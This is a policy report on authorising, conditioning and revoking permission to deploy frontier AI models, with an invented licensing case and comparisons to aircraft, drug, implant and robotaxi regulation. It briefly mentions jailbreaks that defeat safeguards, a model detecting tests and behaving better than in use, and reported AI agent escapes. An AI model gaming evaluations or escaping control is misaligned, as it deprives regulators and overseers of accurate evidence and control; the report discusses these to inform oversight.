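# Granting, conditioning and revoking permission to operate frontier AI models

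## What it means to authorise a frontier AI model

An operating authorisation for a frontier AI model is official permission to make the model available to people outside the company that built it. A public authority grants it based on evidence about the model's risks, and can attach conditions to it and later suspend or revoke it. Governments have long run systems like this for aircraft and medicines. Nobody has yet built a complete one for frontier AI, though several countries have rules that serve some of the same functions.

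A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a moving benchmark, since a model counts as frontier only by comparison with its rivals. Laws need a firmer threshold, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments settled on the computing power used in training, usually 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, which developers often learn only after training, or even after release. Thresholds can also be financial. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed US rules that would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending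 above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, officials set the threshold using classified benchmarks of a model's skill at cyberattack and defence, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### How a model reaches its users

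Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages. The developer first assembles thousands of specialised chips, which it owns or rents. It then trains the model, which starts out as a structure of random numbers that can do nothing useful. Training runs huge amounts of data through this structure and adjusts the numbers, called weights, until the output improves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, defines weights as the parameters that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons, and anyone who has the file of weights has the model.

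Before deployment, the last stage, the developer adds safeguards. It trains the model further to refuse certain requests and uses classifiers, programs that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs. Staff may also monitor accounts for signs of abuse. A technique that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak.

Developers deploy models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on computers they control and give users access through a website or programming interface. This lets them repair a safeguard overnight, cut off a customer, or switch the model off. They can also publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. No official order can recall those copies. A regulator can therefore approve a hosted model with some doubt remaining and correct the decision later, but for downloadable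 weights it must rely almost entirely on what it knows before release.

Requiring permission only for deployment also misses risks that arise earlier. Smith gives the example of a foreign state stealing a model from a badly secured data centre during training. A check at release would come too late to prevent this. He proposes either licensing the earlier stages as well, or requiring a licence only for deployment but refusing it to developers who trained their models carelessly.

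### What an authorisation is not

Registration, certification, evaluation and audit are often discussed alongside authorisation, and all of them can inform it, but none is itself an authorisation.

When a developer registers a model, it tells an authority that the model exists and who is responsible for it. The authority records this and need not judge whether the model is safe. (Chinese law uses "registration" for the lighter of two procedures. The heavier one, filing, involves some examination of the model.) Certification is a statement by a body, often private, that a product or company met a written standard on a given date. Customers may insist on a certificate, but it gives no right to deploy unless a law grants one.

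An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An audit is a broader, independent examination of a developer's models, practices or claims, using information the public does not have. An evaluator can find that a model helps novices write attack software, and an auditor can find that the company's own report left this out. Someone with legal power still has to decide whether to take the model off the market, which requires a judgement about acceptable risk that the test result alone does not settle.

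Under a liability system, by contrast, a developer can release a model whenever it likes, but pays damages if a court later finds it responsible for harm. Smith attributes the support for licensing to the worry that some harms from advanced AI would be so severe that rules which apply only afterwards are unsuitable. He also warns that heavy or overbroad licensing requirements could entrench a few powerful companies and halt progress needlessly.

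An authority can also license a company instead of a model, much as governments charter banks. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed doing both in October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years, with separate federal approval of each high-risk system before release. A charter determines which companies may be in the business, but it does little to establish whether a particular model is fit for release. An operating authorisation records the decision about the model.

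### One model through the whole cycle

Suppose a developer called Northlake has trained a model called Heron. Both are invented, as are the regulator and all the figures below.

In January, Northlake applies for permission to offer Heron through its website and programming interface, but not to publish the weights. The application contains evaluation results, a description of the safeguards, Northlake's safety framework (its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on release), an account of how the company protects the weights from theft, and a plan for who will get access.

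The regulator's staff read the file and look for gaps. An outside auditor gets access to Heron and to Northlake's internal records, and repeats the most important tests. The auditor's jailbreaks get working attack code out of the model in 30 of 200 attempts. The regulator could refuse authorisation at this point, or it could choose from the milder responses Belfield lists: requiring more tests, more safeguards, or further training on different data. Northlake retrains Heron and adds a classifier, and the auditor's jailbreaks then succeed in 2 of 200 attempts. Whether 2 is few enough depends on what the attack code could do and how many people will try to get it.

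The regulator grants permission in April. The document specifies a version of Heron, hosted access and the safeguards in place, because the evidence covered only that combination. The approval is provisional for the first three months, during which Northlake may serve only 500 business customers while it gathers evidence from real use.

As conditions of the authorisation, Northlake must check the identity of anyone who uses Heron for security work, keep logs, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and submit to another audit in a year. If Northlake breaks a condition, the regulator can act even if nobody has been hurt, whereas a court hearing a claim for damages normally could not.

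Monitoring starts on the first day of release. Smith thinks many models will probably show new capabilities and weaknesses after deployment, however carefully their developers tested them. So Northlake samples Heron's traffic for dangerous uses, the auditor reruns old tests, and outside researchers report the jailbreaks they find. By July the results are good enough for the regulator to lift the limit of 500 customers.

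In August Northlake redesigns Heron's website, which needs no approval. It also wants to let Heron work unattended for days inside customers' computer systems. The weights would stay the same, but the January evidence concerned a model that answered questions while a user watched. The regulator treats the plan as a substantial modification, a change large enough to require a new assessment. The approved version stays on sale in the meantime.

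Then in October a researcher publishes a jailbreak that works most of the time. The regulator orders Northlake to switch off Heron's coding features for 30 days but lets everything else run. This is a suspension, a temporary measure that the regulator can impose before anyone knows exactly what failed. If Northlake's repair had passed a retest, the regulator would have lifted the order and the April permission would have resumed. That would have been the simplest form of reinstatement.

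The investigation, however, reveals that Northlake's own staff had found the same jailbreak in September and kept it out of the company's incident reports. The permission depended on those reports being honest, so a better classifier cannot fix the problem, and the regulator revokes the permission. Heron goes offline for outside users, and Northlake has to apply again from the beginning. It does so the following spring, with a new safety team and an auditor who reads the incident logs directly, and receives a narrower permission than before.

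If Northlake had published Heron's weights in April, the suspension and revocation would have shut down Northlake's own service but would not have stopped people from running downloaded copies.

### The real institutions

No existing body has all the powers of Heron's regulator, but four do some of the work of that regulator or its auditor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's testing body. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates how much frontier models can do on their own.

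### Where the idea came from

Licensing entered mainstream politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Asked what he would do first, he proposed a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He said the agency "can take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a research paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing the same year. Belfield cites it as one of the sources of the practice of tying scrutiny to computing power. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licence for advanced models in their bipartisan framework.

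In September 2024, Belfield described how the rules of the time could lead to a "release gate". Companies were then expected to share the results of their own safety tests with governments. In his sequence, independent bodies would later run such tests too, and regulators would eventually use the results to decide whether a high-risk model could be released. He expected this to happen gradually, with each step building on duties that companies had already accepted.

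Political support for licensing weakened for a while. When Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier licensing proposal with his new request for regulation that "does not slow us down". CSIS found the same shift in the US states. California's governor vetoed the most demanding bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024, while milder laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks passed in California and New York the next year.

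Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, revived the question of authorisation in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, described a process in which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June created only a voluntary review. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to take Mythos and its sister model Fable offline, and OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported that officials were to approve access customer by customer. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration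 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The critics are right about the effect, since OpenAI did wait for clearance. But that clearance was a poor example of an authorisation. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and bounded timelines, from official discretion. She found no published criteria or defined timelines in the government's handling of these models.

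Members of Congress have since offered several alternatives. Two Republican representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. It centres on independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model and would bar every other agency from suspending one. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could become law.

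### The position in December 2026

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide to the rules, providers must file before they launch a generative AI service of their own to the Chinese public. The duty covers ordinary chatbots as well as frontier models, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services by the end of October. The European Union imposes duties on developers without licensing each release, and the Commission can investigate and fine them afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. In the United States, California and New York require disclosure but let the developer decide whether to release, while Illinois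 has also approved compulsory outside evaluation. The federal government relies on a voluntary accord and on voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, which expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The federal government finalised its review framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers. The June export controls showed that Washington can also stop a model after release. Britain, too, depends on developers' cooperation for testing before release.

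## How aircraft, drugs, medical devices and driverless cars gain and lose approval

The regulators of aircraft, drugs, medical devices and driverless cars routinely use most of the powers that Heron's imaginary regulator has. Each has also had a public failure, after which investigators or courts established what the company had known and what anyone had checked.

### Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX

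An airliner needs several permissions before it can carry passengers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, describes the two that the manufacturer needs. A type certificate approves the design of the aircraft and its parts, and a production certificate lets the company build copies of that design. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also issues an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft.

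To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show through analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests that the design meets published safety rules. The manufacturer produces nearly all of this evidence, and its staff also do much of the checking. The FAA lets certain Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, decide on its behalf whether a system complies.

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX by amending a certificate from 1967. The new model had larger engines that made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how little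 the FAA was told about MCAS. Boeing did not classify the software as safety-critical, which would have drawn closer scrutiny. When it activated wrongly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to give the FAA this result and did not. In 2016 an authorised representative, a Boeing employee appointed to act on the FAA's behalf, raised concerns within the company, but not with the FAA, about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Both problems were central to the two later crashes.

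Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the transport department's inspector general largely agreed, but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The committee's staff saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months as evidence against the rules themselves.

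The first crash, of Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA (2020) says it waited until satellite tracking data and wreckage pointed to a common cause. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, four and a half months after the first crash.

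The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. This time the FAA made every compliance decision about MCAS itself. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time, and the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it. Only about 50 of those hours were the FAA's own flight or simulator tests; its other test evidence came from analysing over 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing. Boeing began by changing only how MCAS switched on and reset. The review then widened and found a very unlikely computer failure that would also have required pilots to react quickly, which Boeing had to fix as well.

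The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the other steps, which included workload tests with airline crews, audits of how Boeing wrote the software, and public comment on the design changes. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped test the new pilot training. When the FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, airlines still had to modify their aircraft and retrain their pilots. The FAA also decided to carry out an in-person inspection of each MAX built during the grounding before certifying it.

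### Drugs: Makena

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug after trials show that it benefits patients or improves a measure already known to predict that benefit. For serious illnesses without good treatments, the FDA can grant accelerated approval if the drug has an effect on a surrogate, an earlier measurement that is only reasonably likely to predict the benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and if that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval through an expedited procedure.

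Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA drug centre's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) describes a trial of 463 women at 19 American university centres, in which 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% of those on a placebo. The researchers had not designed the trial to show whether the babies were healthier. In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that births before 37 weeks were not an adequate stand-in for the babies' health. After later research showed that babies born only slightly early also face higher risks, the FDA accepted the measure and approved Makena in February 2011.

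The confirmatory trial ran from 2009 to 2018 and enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. It found no effect on early births or on the babies' health. The approval had made the trial harder to run, because American women could now get the drug from their doctors and had little reason to risk a placebo. The company therefore recruited mostly abroad, especially in Russia and Ukraine. Covis, which by then owned Makena, later argued that the trial's participants differed too much from the American women in the earlier study.

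The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing nine days later, but it didn't take place for another two years. According to Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, the FDA took ten months to grant the request, and the two sides then spent a year on document disputes, the choice of advisers and the wording of the questions for them. Covis conceded that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, but wanted to keep the drug on the market for a high-risk group that it had identified from 87 of the 1,708 participants. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during another trial, and Witten recommended withdrawal.

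The FDA withdrew the preterm birth drug Makena on 6 April 2023, 12 years after approval and two and a half years after the withdrawal was proposed (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). BioPharma Dive reported that the agency refused a request from the manufacturer, Covis, to delay the effective date, but doctors could keep using stock that pharmacies already held, according to the FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*. Covis had told the withdrawal hearing that use had fallen by 45% since the failed trial was published. To return to the market, Makena would need a new randomised, placebo-controlled trial, which the FDA's drug centre thought feasible in the United States only if the drug was off the market.

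Confirmatory trials often run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had missed their original deadline. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurers, spent over $18 billion in four years on the drugs with late trials. Congress tightened the law in 2022, including by adding a requirement to start the confirmatory trial before approval (AJMC, 2025). That requirement would not have helped with Makena, whose trial was already under way in 2009.

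### Medical devices: the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, most medical devices go on sale without approval from a public agency. The manufacturer of a high-risk device hires a notified body, a private company designated by a national authority. The notified body reviews the design file and clinical evidence, audits the factory's quality system, and issues a certificate that allows sales across the Union. National authorities can still order a dangerous device off the market.

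Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants under a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP's file named an approved medical gel, but by 2001 at the latest the company was filling most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. The EU Court of Justice described the inspections in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), which began when a German patient sued the certifier. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never had an implant tested or examined the company's business records, which would have shown what silicone PIP was buying. Former staff said they cleared away the industrial ingredients before the inspectors came.

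American inspectors had found serious manufacturing faults at PIP's factory in 2000, when the company was trying to sell a different, saline-filled implant in the United States. The FDA sent PIP a warning letter, but the company kept its European certificate. French surgeons later reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing, and the French medicines agency inspected the factory in mid-March 2010. It found the unapproved gel and ordered the implants off the market within two weeks.

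PIP went into liquidation that month, so no one had to decide whether to restore its certificate. The order stopped new operations, but hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants, and in December 2011 the French government advised those in France to have them removed. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess PIP's quality system, not to test implants. The Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The ruling was a reasonable reading of the rules at the time and gave good reason to change them. Under the EU's 2017 device regulation, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least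 once every five years and test samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, and under several current proposals AI developers would choose and pay their auditors too.

### Driverless cars: Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage of introducing driverless cars. A company can test its cars with a safety driver, then test them empty, and finally deploy them for the public. Charging for rides requires a further permit from the state's utilities commission. At each stage the company must meet more conditions, such as insurance, a remote link to the car and instructions for the police. The DMV relies on the company's own tests and its signed statement that the cars are safe, and does not give the cars a driving test itself.

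Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held all three DMV permits on 2 October 2023, when another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, driving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the California DMV, the video they saw ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had moved again. The officials learned this from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise said publicly that it had shared the material promptly. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had meant to play the full video and had relied on it to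 show the dragging, which none of them pointed out. The firm also concluded that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the whole video.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV would have had to hold within 21 days, but a request would not have paused the suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that the suspension had no set end and did not affect Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver.

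To get its permits back, Cruise had to convince the DMV that it had corrected the faults. It withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, replaced its leadership and eventually returned to California with safety drivers. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, before Cruise had regained permission to operate in California without a human driver.

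| | Who produced the evidence | What led to withdrawal | Time to withdraw | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing, with Boeing staff making some findings for the FAA | Data linking two crashes | 3 days from the second crash | After 20 months |
| Makena | Academic researchers, then the drug's owners | Failed confirmatory trial | 2.5 years from the proposal | None |
| PIP implants | PIP, with a certifier it paid | Ruptures, then an inspection | 2 weeks from the inspection | None |
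| Cruise | Cruise | Crash and undisclosed footage | 22 days from the crash | None for driverless service |

Much of the difference in speed comes from whether the regulator had to hear the company's objections before stopping the product. The FAA, the French agency and the DMV could each act first. Covis was entitled to a hearing beforehand, and Makena stayed on sale throughout. Leaving it on sale was easier to defend for a drug that seemed ineffective than it would have been for one that was killing patients, though the FDA also listed blood clots among Makena's risks.

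### When approval regulation works

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered whether to extend this kind of system to frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments on a product and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The FDA's system clearly fits this definition, but California's permits fit it less well because they depend so much on the company's word.

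Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier AI. A drug regulator knows what product it is licensing, but it is hard to say where an AI product begins and ends. Drug trials can estimate the odds of known harms, but nobody can yet list all the serious harms from AI, let alone estimate their probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. A drug's side effects mostly affect the person who takes it, while a model may also harm people who never used it. Responsibility for a model is often divided among the company that trained it, others that adapt it, and the businesses that build it into their services.

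They recommend learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could remove some of these obstacles over time. They do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible.

The four failures show that the older products fit the ideal less neatly than the comparison suggests. The MAX was the twelfth variant of a half-century-old design, and the inspector general, as quoted by AVweb, complained that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft. Models do change far more often than aircraft, but the product is hard to define mainly because of everything around the weights. A developer can alter a hosted model's instructions, tools and safeguards in an afternoon. The weights themselves are a file, and a regulator can check that the file in use is identical to the one it tested, which it could not do with two aeroplanes.

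A bigger difference is agreement on what to measure. The FDA and its advisers argued for years over whether births before 37 weeks were a good surrogate, but everyone agreed that the drug was supposed to produce healthier babies, so a trial was able to settle the matter. Most tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models also use surrogates. A score on a set of hacking exercises stands in for the damage that real attackers would do with the model, and no ethical trial could give real attackers the model and measure the harm. Developers can get closer by giving a task to two groups of novices, only one of which has the model, but the novices are still volunteers in a controlled setting. An authority that approved a model on such tests would be granting something like accelerated approval with little prospect of a confirmatory trial.

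Harm after release is also easier to recognise in the older fields. An airliner crash is obvious, and flight recorders help to explain it. If criminals use a model to write an attack program, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, and the attackers might have managed without it. Makena is the closest parallel, since no doctor could tell from one patient whether it had worked. Only a large trial with a control group could show that it did not. Aviation regulators also guard against failures that have never happened, as the FAA did with the MAX's flight computers, and supporters of approval can point to this. But engineers can estimate the risk of such failures from an aircraft's design and the record of its parts, and nobody understands the inner workings of a frontier model well enough to do the same.

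A developer's tests are easier to repeat for AI models than for drugs. The FDA could reanalyse the data on the drug Makena, but another trial would have taken about a decade. A regulator with access to a model can rerun many tests within days if it has the computing power and skilled staff. However, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

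Aviation also makes Carpenter and Ezell's point about divided responsibility look less serious. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had passed through a repair firm in Florida, and the FAA later revoked that firm's certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Manufacturers, repairers, airlines and pilots hold separate permissions under aviation law, so a regulator can revoke one without revoking the others. An AI law could give separate permissions to a developer and the companies that adapt its model. Harm that spreads to bystanders is also a reason for regulators to act before release, since bystanders never chose the product and cannot protect themselves by avoiding it.

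Those who favour approval regulation usually borrow from several systems instead of copying the FDA. Mark and Scher take certification from aviation, supervision in stages from drugs, and accident prevention from nuclear power, where a reactor needs one permit for construction and another for operation. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and one before deployment. Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West, in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), emphasise information most, arguing that a company that cannot sell until it has satisfied the regulator has a strong reason to produce evidence that would otherwise not exist. On this view, AI testing is immature partly because there is no such requirement, and it is a mistake to wait for better tests before introducing one.

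That is probably the best answer to Carpenter and Ezell, though it supports a duty to produce and hand over evidence more than it supports a confident verdict on safety. The MAX, PIP and Cruise cases also support such a duty, because in all three the company held information that could have changed the decision and the official or certifier did not have it. Even without an agreed measure of AI risk, a regulator can require a developer to disclose its test results, can inspect its records without notice, and can suspend its permission if it hides an incident.

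When to require approval for frontier AI models remains in dispute. Mark and Scher observe that governments have tended to act after disasters, as when the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They fear that a first disaster with a misaligned AI system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might leave no chance to learn. Carpenter and Ezell's advice to experiment and learn makes more sense if early failures are survivable, as they have been in aviation. Anyone who doubts that early AI failures would be survivable has reason to accept a cruder approval system sooner.

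Either kind of system would have to move faster than the regimes it is modelled on. Mark and Scher say that an AI regime would need to be more agile than earlier ones, but they concede that American administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology. The Boeing 737 MAX was still a valuable aircraft after 20 months on the ground. Most frontier models would be obsolete by then, so suspending one for the length of such a review would amount to revoking its approval.

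## What an authorisation covers and when a changed model needs a new one

In the Heron example, the permission named one version of the model, one way of reaching it and one set of safeguards. A legislature could instead license the weights alone, the developer, the auditor who checks the developer, or each use customers make of the model. That choice determines what the regulator examines and which later changes require a new decision.

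### What a licence could attach to

Weights are the easiest of these to identify because they are a single file. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the EU's AI Act separates a model, which is essentially its weights, from a system, which is a specific setup built on the model. But a licence for the weights alone would let Northlake switch off Heron's classifier the day after approval, while a licence that also covered the safeguards would prohibit this. The regulator would then have more decisions to make, because developers adjust safeguards far more often than they train models. If the weights are published, users can remove the safeguards, so the regulator can judge only the weights.

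*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes licensing each use of a model separately. An application would describe the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, the technical controls and the intended use. An authority would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and approve it only if every score reached the threshold for that country and field. Saparning defines risk as expected harm but requires a high score for it, so the risk scale would have to be reversed. A hospital and a bank would need separate permissions for the same model. Licensing by use makes sense where the danger depends on the setting, but nobody could list in advance everything people will do with a general chatbot.

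The government could also license auditors and have them check developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Developers could opt in, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the biggest developers hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. Only auditors would need a licence under the bill. Large developers would have to register and report, but they would not need permission to release a model.

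### The case for regulating developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should single out large developers instead of models or uses. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

The computing power used in training has weaknesses as a test of which models need authorisation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which did better the more computing power it used on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total used in training is also hard to define. A developer may restart a failed training run, use one model to generate training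 data for another, or let a model go on learning after release, and lawmakers would have to decide whether each of these counts. Whatever they decided, developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

A second argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. The two could be dangerous together even if each passed a test on its own.

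Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a law can define a new model, since developers constantly retrain, combine and extend old ones. A rule for companies could avoid the question by requiring each developer to report at fixed intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and to report major decisions in between. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball argued in 2026, in a passage that the blogger Zvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, that rules for companies are also less open to the objection that a language model is protected speech.

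Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the best reply themselves. If dangerous capabilities spread, a model well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and a $1 billion spending test would not cover its developer. They admit they have no very good answer, beyond making society more resilient and noting that the largest developers would still need their own rules. The worry has become more pressing since they wrote. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Chinese startups, which often publish their weights, made significant progress in closing the gap with the American leaders.

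Their proposal also solves less of the definitional problem than they suggest. Under their scheme, a developer must report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk, so somebody still has to decide which changes are that large. A regulator that wants to stop a release must also be able to say what it is stopping. Their argument therefore works best for continuing duties such as security, record-keeping and incident reporting, and less well for permission to release.

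### Which models and developers the rules cover

None of the rules below requires permission before release, but a licensing law would need a test of the same kind.

| Rule | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later training by the developer | A public report with each release, incident reports, possible emergency orders |
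| FRONTIER Act: large developer | Also, over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developer | Also, over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified benchmark of cyber skill, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |

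The EU's computing threshold already covers many unremarkable models. In mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models that had probably crossed it, and 22 more that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The threshold also misses some capable models. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini and its successors o3-mini and o4-mini probably fell below it. Outsiders cannot easily check, because many developers do not publish their computing totals. When Epoch AI estimated totals from benchmark scores instead, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a regulator would need the developer's own records to decide whether a model near the threshold had crossed it.

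The FRONTIER Act sets the line ten times higher, but that only delays the point at which many models cross it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The bill's two upper tiers impose heavier duties only on developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. This exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a company that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing. A small team that built a dangerous model with efficient methods would escape the bill entirely. A mediocre model could still cross the computing threshold if its developer trained it inefficiently. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even though they would need to be lower if better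 algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models with less computing.

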